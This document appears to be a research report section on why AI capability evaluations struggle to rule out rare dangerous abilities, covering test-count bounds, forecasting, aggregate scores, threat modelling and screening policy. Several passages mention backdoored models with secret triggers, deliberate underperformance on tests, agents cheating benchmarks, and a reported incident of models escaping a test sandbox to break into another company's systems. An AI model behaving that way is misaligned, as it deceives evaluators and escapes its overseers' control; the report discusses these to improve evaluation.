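Even an evaluator who elicits a model's full ability can test only some of the tasks an attacker might try. If the model fails every tested task, how much that proves depends on how the evaluator chose those tasks and how they relate to the untested ones.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 tasks at random from a large collection, and the model fails every one. If its true success rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate on the collection is below about 1%. In general,

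tests needed = ln(1/η) / q

where q is the success rate to rule out and η is the accepted chance of missing it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives this formula for rare behaviours of any kind.

The 1% limit applies to an average over the collection, which can hide a narrow ability. If the model always succeeds on one task in 10,000 and fails the rest, 300 random tests will miss the ability 97% of the time. The evaluator would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one of those tasks.

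The limit also holds only for tasks drawn in the same way. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test on data with very little snow, and that someone then drives in a region where it snows on nearly every trip. An attacker who has found the model's strength is like that driver, because a task that makes up one in 10,000 of the evaluator's draws makes up all of the attacker's. Srivastava considers two models that differ only on the rare tasks, and proves that for at least one of them, any estimate based on n random tests will have an average error of at least

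(δ × L / 4) × (1 − q)^n

where q is now the share of rare tasks in the test, δ is their share in actual use, and L is the difference between the two models' results on them. For the attacker, δ and L can both be 1. With 300 tests, the error is then at least 24 percentage points.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing every slice separately, but that requires many tests. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 384 tests (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²), so 1,000 unrelated slices take 384,000. Writing them would cost about $300,000 at the $0.79 per item that Bouzenia and Pradel reported. About 50 of the 1,000 estimates would still be off by more than 5 points by chance. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 are within 5 points, the evaluator would need about 1,650 tests per slice.

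Looking only for large strengths takes far fewer tests. If the model fails every test in a slice, 59 tests are enough to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Five are enough to make a success rate of 50% unlikely, since a model with that rate would fail all five only 3% of the time. Screening 1,000 slices would take 59,000 tests for the 5% threshold or 5,000 for the 50% threshold. However, the total grows in proportion to the number of slices, and the evaluator has to know what the slices are.

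### Testing many environments

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask whether choosing tests more cleverly could avoid this growth. They define a capability as a property of a model across a whole family of tasks, including untested ones. For addition, the family is every possible sum, and the capability might be the model's error rate on each sum or its highest error rate on any of them. The evaluator sees only the marked answers but may choose each question based on earlier results. A procedure counts as reliable only if it works for every model the evaluator might face.

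In the first setting, there are m environments, each with its own mix of questions, and the evaluator wants the model's error rate in all of them to within ε. Wu and colleagues prove that if the environments are unrelated, the number of tests must be at least of the order of

m / ε².

The proof uses a worst-case model. Each environment contains a single question, and a separate coin toss decides whether the model gets it wrong with probability ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. With ε at 5 points, these rates are 60% and 40%, so any estimate within 5 points of the true rate must distinguish them. Because the coin tosses are separate, answers from one environment provide no information about the others. If the evaluator runs n tests across m environments, at least one environment gets no more than n/m of them on average. Telling a 60% error rate from a 40% one takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, so n/m must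 be at least of that order.

Wu and colleagues remark that the same limit applies even if the evaluator wants only the error rate in the worst environment. Any of the m environments could be the worst, so the evaluator still has to examine them all.

The paper is about hidden errors, but the argument should apply equally to hidden successes, an inference Wu and colleagues don't draw. The proof requires only that each answer has one of two outcomes, so swapping "right" and "wrong" swaps the two rates, and the model's worst environment becomes its best. An evaluator who wants to know how good a model is at its best task therefore faces the same m/ε² limit, unless something connects the tasks.

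The proof uses success rates near 50%, but a dangerous ability may appear where success rates are otherwise near zero. Each environment then needs on the order of 1/ε tests instead of 1/ε², as in the drop from 384 to 59, but the evaluator still has to multiply that number by m.

### When environments overlap

The evaluator can do much better if the same questions occur in several environments. They can then draw all the questions from one pool and reuse the answers. To estimate the result for a particular environment, they give each answer a weight:

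weight = how common the question is in the environment / how common it is in the pool.

If a few answers have very large weights, the estimate depends mostly on those few and is unreliable. Wu and colleagues measure this with a quantity called the χ²-radius, V. For each environment, take the average squared weight over the pool and subtract 1. V is the largest of these values when the evaluator has chosen the pool that makes the largest value as small as possible. The number of tests needed is then at most of the order of

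(1 + V) × ln(m/η) / ε²

where η is again the accepted chance of a wrong result.

Suppose there are 1,000 environments, and each uses a different half of the pool's questions, with every question in that half used equally often. Every weight is then 2 or 0, the average squared weight is 2, and V is at most 1. With η at 5%, the multiplier in front of 1/ε² is about 20 instead of at least 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Because the multiplier grows logarithmically with the number of environments, a million environments would raise it only to about 34. Wu and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

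If no two environments share a question, V is m − 1 and the advantage disappears. This is usually the case when an evaluator divides a benchmark into separate topics, because each question then belongs to only one topic. V depends on which questions the environments share, not on whether the model uses the same skill to answer different questions, so two kinds of software flaw could require almost identical skills and still count as unrelated.

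### Rules with hidden exceptions

Some capabilities are more like rules, such as being able to add any two numbers, and a few exceptions can matter even if they hardly change the average. Wu and colleagues consider a family of N tasks and an evaluator who wants to know how many of them the model gets wrong, to within M. They prove that no procedure using T tests can do this for every model, even with only a two-thirds chance of being right, if

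T × (2M + 1) ≤ N / 4.

(The result holds when N is large and the models can be complex enough to compare two numbers.)

The proof compares a model that makes no errors with one that gets a run of 2M + 1 consecutive tasks wrong, starting at a random place. Under the condition above, T tests have at most a 25% chance of including any task from the run. If they include none, the two models give identical answers on the tests. One has no errors and the other has 2M + 1, so any single estimate is off by more than M for at least one of them. If the evaluator is equally likely to face either model, the estimate will be off by more than M at least three-eighths of the time.

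Swapping successes and errors, as before, turns the perfect model into one that fails at everything and the run of errors into a run of successes. For example, with about 1.1 trillion tasks and a million tests, the evaluator couldn't reliably tell a model that fails at everything from one that succeeds at about 275,000 tasks. That is only one task in four million, but the model would succeed every time an attacker used it for one of those tasks.

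Choosing tests adaptively doesn't help if the run could be anywhere, because a series of failures gives no clue about where to look next. Limiting the evaluation to simple models doesn't help either, because the model in the proof only has to check whether a task's number lies between two limits.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Marking a test only as passed or failed loses information. A model that fails a task may have had a 1% chance of success or almost none, and near misses may show what would happen with more tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict results for far more requests than they test.

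"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour of interest, and then measures how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. It writes the highest probability as 10^(−d) and finds that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies d by roughly the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is about 10^(−5) among 100 requests and 10^(−3) among 1,000. Because d falls from 5 to 3, the factor is 0.6, so d should be 1.8 for 10,000 requests and 1.08 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 1.6% and 8.3%. The method fits this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the sample, because typical ones give little information about the extremes.

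Jones and colleagues' main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

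The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors of that size could be very small in absolute terms.

Most of these forecasts concern the probability that a model writes one specific sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling thousands of answers. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The experiments also measure propensity more than ability, since the model was usually refusing requests for information it had.

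Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast how repeated attempts affect success rates, both for mathematics and coding and for harmful behaviour. A common method plots success rates at low numbers of attempts on logarithmic axes and extends the line. They find that this often misleads, because success after thousands of attempts depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, which barely affect the early part of the line. Instead, they use a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve, to estimate how success rates vary from task to task, and they devote more attempts to the hard tasks.

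In the earlier example with an average success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 87% if all targets are equally hard to 39% if their success rates follow one plausible beta distribution (parameters 0.2 and 9.8). Kazdan and colleagues assume that every attempt at a given task has the same chance of success, so their forecasts don't cover attackers who learn from their failures.

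Estimating very low probabilities by brute force takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the model so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but requires access to the model's weights. They also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence of a low probability for others.

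All these methods need some sign of the behaviour in the sample. If an ability covers one task in 10,000, a sample of 900 tasks has a 91% chance of containing no examples of it. The highest probabilities may still give a warning if the model is slightly better than expected at related tasks, but if the ability is completely isolated, the forecast will miss it. Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests will come from the same source as the tested ones, and that users won't adapt their requests to the model. They checked their forecasts on at most a thousand times as many requests as they tested, far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

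### Do tests give only a lower limit?

The statistical results assume that the evaluator accurately measures the model's ability on each task tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this assumption does not hold when a model fails a task. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better elicitation, perhaps by a method nobody has invented yet. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance, and they may never think to test the relevant task. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

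On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original 5% was far from an upper limit on what the model could do.

Even the lower limit depends on accurate marking, as the false alarms in AISLE's test showed.

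Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, turn the lower-limit idea into a mathematical model. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of a model's danger. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, then

chance of missing that a model has passed a threshold = e^(−r × g)

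where r is the sensitivity of the tests and g is how far the model is above the threshold. With a sensitivity of 1, tests will miss a model that is one level above the threshold 37% of the time, and one that is three levels above it 5% of the time. If the sensitivity is only 0.5, the second figure rises to 22%. The estimate therefore falls further behind as models advance into areas with few good tests.

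The single scale of danger is a strong simplification because a model with one narrow strength can be more dangerous in that area than in others. A sensitive test for a more severe ability could miss that strength completely.

An argument from inability also has to show that an attack requires the missing ability. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that this would require both great skill at avoiding detection and an understanding of its own situation, and tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes the premise that both are required. The reviewers point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any attempt at concealment. A security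 evaluation could have the same weakness, because an attacker may find a route that avoids the step the model can't do.

The reviewers also ask how long such a conclusion stays valid, since developers are working to improve many of these abilities. They recommend stating in advance what observations would overturn it.

### Real models are more predictable

The impossibility results cover every possible model, including ones whose successes on different tasks are unrelated. Real models learn from data, and what they learn usually applies to many tasks. Benchmark scores correlate with one another, which would not happen if abilities were scattered at random.

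Wu and colleagues acknowledge that structure of this kind can make testing far more powerful. Their example is a family of models that each check whether a fixed set of the input's binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Any two models that use different sets disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss a wrong model only about once in a million times, however many inputs there are.

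Language models have no such exact guarantee, but partial structure also helps. Suppose the ability that covers one task in 10,000 comes from a skill that also lets the model solve a broader group of tasks, which makes up 1% of the collection. Then 300 random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one task from that group, compared with a 3% chance of including one that requires the narrow ability itself. The evaluator would still have to notice the unexpected success and investigate it using the search methods described earlier.

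This reply is weaker for a model that someone has deliberately tampered with. Srivastava proves that, under a common assumption in cryptography, someone could build a model that misbehaves only when it receives a secret signal, and no practical amount of outside testing would reveal the misbehavior. A developer could hide an ability for later use in the same way. There is no obvious reason to expect ordinary training to produce anything so well hidden.

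Evaluators can also choose what to sample. Barnett and Thiergart accept that results on some tasks in a set predict results on other tasks in the same set. If the 300 failures were all on realistic examples of the one step an attacker needs, the 1% limit would apply to that step instead of to a huge mixed collection of tasks. It would still be uncertain whether the examples resemble the real task and whether the evaluator elicited the model's best performance.

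### Attackers have to search too

An ability that no human can find is of no use to a human attacker. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators assessing misuse need to consider only what people could get the model to do, whereas a model acting on its own might use abilities that nobody had managed to bring out. For misuse, evaluators therefore have to search for dangerous abilities better than attackers do, but they don't have to prove that none exist.

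Suppose evaluators run n random tests and attackers make k random attempts on the same collection of tasks. If a hidden ability covers a share q of the tasks, and the model always succeeds on those,

chance that evaluators miss it and attackers find it = (1 − q)^n × (1 − (1 − q)^k).

The chance that evaluators miss an ability but attackers find it is small when the ability is common, because the evaluators will probably find it, and when it is extremely rare, because the attackers probably won't. The table gives the highest value of this chance across all values of q.

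| Attackers' attempts compared with evaluators' tests | Highest chance that only the attackers find the ability |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 3.5% |
| Equally many | 25% |
| 10 times as many | 72% |
| 100 times as many | 95% |

These figures are for a single hidden ability. If a model has several, attackers are more likely to find at least one that the evaluators missed.

Attackers can easily make more attempts in total than evaluators. A thousand people making 30 attempts each would have a 95% chance of finding an ability that covers one task in 10,000. Evaluators also often have to finish before a model's release, while attackers can continue for as long as the model is available and try new scaffolds as they appear. If one attacker publishes a successful method, others can use it without searching for their own.

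Still, counting attempts exaggerates the attackers' advantage. Many attackers will repeat the same obvious ideas, and some won't recognise a success. Evaluators may also have versions of the model without safety training, and may be able to train the model further on the task. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators with these advantages can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state with large resources and specialised expertise. If the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, attackers can train the model themselves, and the evaluators lose most of their advantage.

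## When is an aggregate score enough for a security decision?

Testing can rarely prove that a dangerous ability is absent, but governments and developers still have to make decisions about AI. A government may want to know how fast AI is improving. A developer has to choose which models to test closely, which safeguards they need and whether to release them. An aggregate score can be enough for some of these decisions and not others, because they differ in how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could correct it later.

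An aggregate score is usually enough for tracking progress, because a trend line rests on many models and a hidden strength in one of them hardly affects it. When a developer chooses models for closer testing, including a harmless model wastes some time, but skipping a dangerous one is worse because it may mean that nobody examines it before release. To set safeguards, a developer has to know what the model is good at, and an aggregate score doesn't show whether to restrict biology questions or security work. Release is the hardest decision to base on an aggregate score, especially if the developer publishes the weights, because the model can't then be withdrawn.

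### The case for aggregate scores

Broad scores are quick and cheap to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on how member companies test their most advanced models, estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Tests of specific dangerous skills can take up to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results raise concerns. The trial in which novices tried to learn laboratory skills took eight weeks and involved 153 people, so no developer could repeat it for every model it trains.

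An aggregate score is also more precise than a score on a small subset of the benchmark, where the margin of error can exceed 20 points. Evaluators can often tell from the aggregate score whether one model is slightly better than another, but almost never from the subset score.

In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model. If the new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe without safeguards, the developer infers that the new model is acceptable too. A developer can also argue that a new model is about as capable as an older one and will have the same safeguards. For these comparisons, the Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities, because the results then give some evidence about ability in dangerous fields that nobody has tested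 in full. The general factor makes this inference possible, but it can also hide a narrow strength.

Broad scores can also give early warning. During training, some developers measure how well a model predicts the next word in scientific or technical text. They can do this before the model is able to follow the instructions in an ordinary test. If the score jumps suddenly, they can tighten security or limit access while training continues. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

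Finally, a broad test covers abilities that nobody has singled out for testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that general knowledge benchmarks can detect jumps in ability that specialised ones miss. For example, a test of one step in a virus experiment doesn't measure whether the model has become good at fraud.

### Scores are not security ratings

The bluntest objection comes from *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), a paper from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), an independent research group. Its co-author Gary McGraw compares AI benchmarks to penetration testing in the late 1990s, when companies hired people to break into their systems and took the result as a measure of security. He calls such testing a "badness-ometer" because a successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but a failed attempt doesn't show how secure it is. Barnett and Thiergart made the same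 point about dangerous abilities, arguing that tests can establish only a lower limit on them.

When it announced the paper, BIML (2026) advised using benchmarks to compare models on specific tasks and never as security ratings. BIML is mainly concerned with whether AI systems can withstand attacks, and less with how attackers could use them. A model can be excellent at finding software flaws and still be easy to manipulate. The advice applies to both problems, but the paper doesn't directly show that averages hide dangerous skills. BIML also complains that benchmarks measure narrow performance instead of actual capability, so narrower benchmarks would not satisfy it either.

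BIML also cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that eight of the best-known benchmarks for AI agents could be cheated. An agent could get a nearly perfect score without completing a single task. An inflated score makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but it can also hide risk when a developer compares models. Suppose an older model would have scored 50% without exploiting the test but got 60%, and the developer judged it safe. A new model that scores 55% without exploiting the test will look weaker than the old one, and the developer may skip the closer tests it needs.

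Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that capability scores of any kind are not enough on their own. Companies typically set a capability threshold and promise certain safeguards if a model crosses it. Since nobody has measured the risk itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. The harm also depends on the number of attackers, their targets and how well the victims defend themselves, which benchmarks don't measure.

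### Starting from the attack

The alternative is to start from a threat model and test the abilities that matter to it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder to reach a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. Every attacker starts with some rungs in place, such as expertise, money, equipment or access, and AI may add others. The risk depends on how many rungs are still missing once the attacker has the model.

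The same model, with the same score on a physics benchmark, can therefore pose very different risks depending on who uses it. AI can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges or uranium, so it doesn't bring an ordinary user any closer to a bomb in practice. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has scientists, factories and reactors, so AI help with designing equipment or running simulations could fill some of its remaining gaps.

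To evaluate a model this way, the evaluator names the attacker and the harm, then lists the steps between them. Experts judge which steps would stop that attacker without AI. The evaluator tests the model on those steps, using the kind of prompting, tools and training the attacker could plausibly use, and estimates how much further the attacker would get with the model. CSIS adds that the evaluator should compare this with what the attacker could do with existing tools, rather than with no tools, and ask whether the same ability also helps defenders.

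For cyberattacks, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They sorted records of real attempts to use AI in attacks, collected by Google's threat intelligence staff, into seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then looked for the stages at which AI could cut an attacker's costs most. Their tests include evading detection and hiding who is responsible, skills that ordinary security puzzles tend to leave out. Murray and colleagues found the seven types useful as a starting point but incomplete, because phishing, for example, is usually just one step of an attack.

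The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways of testing against a threat model. One, a bottleneck assessment, tests only the steps that experts think hold attackers back. In biology, developers often use expert performance as the threshold. If a novice with the model still does much worse than an expert at a key task, they take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that help below expert level isn't enough to cause severe harm. To avoid underestimating a determined attacker, developers test versions of the model that rarely refuse, sometimes after extra training on the dangerous skill. They may also leave a margin for better techniques or set an expiry date for the result.

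A bottleneck assessment fails if the experts choose the wrong bottleneck. For example, they might choose inventing a new pathogen and overlook a model that can't do that but could help someone reproduce a known one. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that testing models one at a time can miss the danger from combining them, as when Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced flawed code that neither would produce alone.

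In a threat simulation, people or models attempt a large part of the attack, usually with harmless substitutes. Evaluators don't have to assume which step is hardest, and the result can differ greatly from that of a bottleneck test. In one study described by CSIS, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. In the eight-week laboratory trial, access to models did not significantly change how many people completed the core tasks. Someone who looked only at the written plans would have concluded that the models removed the main obstacle.

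Simulations can overstate the risk because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. They can also understate it, since a result of no effect may just reflect a small sample. Simulations are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them occasionally to learn about the general level of risk, then applying the findings to representative models. This requires judging which models are alike, which in practice will often mean comparing their benchmark scores.

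### From benchmark tasks to an estimate of harm

Murray and colleagues go a step further and convert benchmark results into expected losses in dollars. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to espionage by a leading state. In each one,

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

One model concerns ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a company's data and demand payment. In the model, groups of about ten people with around $1 million attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal data, and then encrypt what is left. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Total losses are therefore about $102 million a year.

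The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step, much as in the earlier five-step example, so the effect of AI help depends on which step it improves. Attackers now succeed at running malicious code half the time, so if AI made that step certain to work, the number of successful attacks would double. Making communication with the hacked machines certain would raise the number by only 11%, because attackers already succeed at that step 90% of the time.

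Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in the ransomware case by considering what an attacker could do with a model able to solve a given benchmark task. They did this in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Because this work takes weeks or months, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and used only these simulated experts for the other eight cases. The table gives the experts' most likely values for the ransomware case. "Current AI" means the best published results in late 2025, and the last column assumes a model that can solve every benchmark task.

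| | Without AI | Current AI | Benchmarks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining more privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data and blocking recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $0.55m | $0.63m | $0.63m |
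| Victim's recovery cost | $0.65m | $0.70m | $0.76m |
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |

No single change is large, but their effects multiply. If the steps missing from the table stay as they were, the chance of success rises from 6.4% to about 10% with current AI and 13% with the benchmarks fully solved. Annual harm rises from about $100 million to roughly $245 million in the first case and $550 million in the second.

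That arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the most likely value of a product can be far from the product of the most likely values. Murray and colleagues instead drew 100,000 random combinations from the experts' ranges. For current AI, the most likely total was $103 million, and 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With the benchmarks fully solved, the most likely total was $196 million, and the range ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion. (The $103 million looks almost the same as the $102 million without AI, but the two figures come from different calculations, so this doesn't mean that AI made no difference.)

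The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger. For two of the nine attacks, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI reduces the harm, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how those experts expressed their uncertainty. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The method is more useful for showing where people disagree. For example, some experts thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups because the main barrier is winning other criminals' trust. The criminal group LockBit asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit.

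### How the estimate loses the detail

The estimates depend on knowing which tasks a model can solve, and developers seldom publish that. Murray and colleagues complain that developers often report one overall score, or a few scores that each average many tasks. A model that solves a task that took the fastest human team 40 minutes may still fail some that took less. An overall score would be enough if every model solved all the tasks up to some level of difficulty and none above it.

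BountyBench, one of their two benchmarks, consists of real software flaws that companies paid people to report. Murray and colleagues used the version in which the model must find the flaw, and ranked the 47 tasks by difficulty, mainly using a language model's judgements. OpenAI's o3 had the best published result, solving five tasks that ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest.

The experts' estimates, however, apply to a model that can solve every task up to a certain rank. To find a suitable rank for o3, Murray and colleagues added the ranks of the tasks it solved, which gives 113. The ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would make 120, so they treated o3 as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. This credits it with 12 tasks it failed and ignores three much harder ones it solved.

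By the same rule, a model that solved only the two hardest tasks (46 + 47 = 93) would count as able to solve the 13 easiest, and the estimate would place it just below o3. So a risk model that starts from separate attack steps can still miss a narrow strength when it converts the test results into a single level. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. They already had task-by-task results here, so better reporting alone would not fix it. The experts would have to give estimates for particular combinations of tasks, which would take far more of their time.

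On Cybench, the benchmark of security puzzles, the overall score did about as well as a more detailed one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 puzzles, or about 20. Its developer also reported success rates of about 99% on easy puzzles, 50% on medium ones and 14% on hard ones. Murray and colleagues counted up from the easiest puzzle and reached the same level in their risk model whether they used the total or added the first half of the medium puzzles to the easy ones. A more cautious method, which counted only the easy puzzles, gave a lower level for the simulated experts and the same level for the human ones. However, success rates for three difficulty bands don't show which kinds of puzzle Claude Sonnet 4.5 can solve.

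Some steps of the attack had no suitable benchmark. Murray and colleagues linked ransom negotiation to Cybench because it includes encryption puzzles, but acknowledged that the fit was poor. The human experts disagreed about whether a model that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating. One argument was that abilities used to improve together because they came from the same general training, but that newer training on tasks with checkable answers can make a model much better at technical work and hardly better at writing. If so, technical scores will become a worse guide to the non-technical steps.

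### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's AI Act uses broad measures to decide which developers must examine their models' risks in detail. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which is an even cruder measure than an average score. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, and the criteria it may consider include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. The developer of a model in either group must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks.

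The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act names four risks to assess, which are cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has lighter requirements for a model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference between them that would be likely to increase the risk. The second condition matters most for narrow strengths, but it covers only differences the developer knows about.

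Companies' own policies combine broad and narrow tests in a similar way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. Some frameworks state which safeguards a model with that capability needs, and others call for a second assessment once the safeguards are in place. But many models are never given those narrow tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip them for models they expect to score well below the leading ones on broad measures such as GPQA, and accept the low expected score as sufficient evidence of lower risk. Developers therefore use aggregate scores both to select models for testing and to clear others for release.

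Public evaluators have been more careful about generalising. In its July 2026 study of open-weight models, AISI drew a conclusion about how far they trail the leading models only for cyber tasks, so it would be a mistake to cite that study in a decision about biology. CSIS recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinate tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

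### Which models would a screen miss?

The practical compromise is to screen models with aggregate scores and clear them with targeted tests. How well this works depends on how much models' actual abilities differ from their predicted ones. Suppose a developer or regulator must assess 100 models and, as in an earlier example, a score of 70% on a narrow test marks a dangerous ability. General scores predict 40% on that test for 60 of the models, 50% for 25 and 60% for 15. Actual scores follow a bell curve around these predictions. The table gives the expected number of dangerous models in each group for two of the spreads found earlier, 6.7 and 10.6 points.

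| Predicted score | Models | Dangerous models, spread of 6.7 | Dangerous models, spread of 10.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 15 | 1.02 | 2.59 |

With the smaller spread, testing only the top 15 models would catch about 97% of the dangerous ones, for 15% of the work of testing them all. With the larger spread, it would catch about 75%, and testing the middle group as well would raise that to 96% while still exempting 60 models. A generous margin therefore handles most ordinary unevenness in ability. The Frontier Model Forum likewise reports that developers may include more models than necessary.

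The calculation covers only models whose strengths are accidental. A model deliberately trained for one task doesn't come from the same bell curve, and no reasonable margin on a general score will catch it. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, but not specialised ones, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. That works if the developer knows the model is specialised and has a reason to say so, but not if an outsider adapts the model after release, because the outsider has no obligation to screen anything. The small Llama model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o would fall far below the AI Act's limit.

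A screen can also miss a model that has gained a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or interpreting laboratory images. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking experts whether such an ability removes an obstacle for attackers, even if the model's general scores are unremarkable. Refusals and deliberate underperformance can also push a score below the cut-off, so a developer has to rule them out before exempting a model.

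Small improvements can add up without triggering a full assessment. When a model seems far from dangerous, developers may accept a modest gain over the previous model without fully testing the new one. If five successive models each improve by two points and the developer compares each only with the one before, the fifth scores ten points higher than the last fully tested model. With the smaller spread in the table, a rise from 50% to 60% makes a dangerous ability more than 40 times as likely. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing each new model with the last fully tested one, or by requiring a full assessment at fixed intervals.

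A model that passes the screen can later become more dangerous, even if its weights don't change, because somebody may find a better scaffold for it or pair it with another model. This matters less when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can monitor and restrict its use. A developer who publishes the weights has to allow, at release, for what people will later learn to do with the model.

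For the most capable models, a security decision made at release may come too late. Misuse by amateurs mostly requires wide access, but a model that acts on its own, or that a foreign government steals, can do harm while it is still in training or testing. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that would help them cheat. A broad score from earlier in training could have been a reason to strengthen the isolation before the test, though it couldn't have shown which flaw the models would find.
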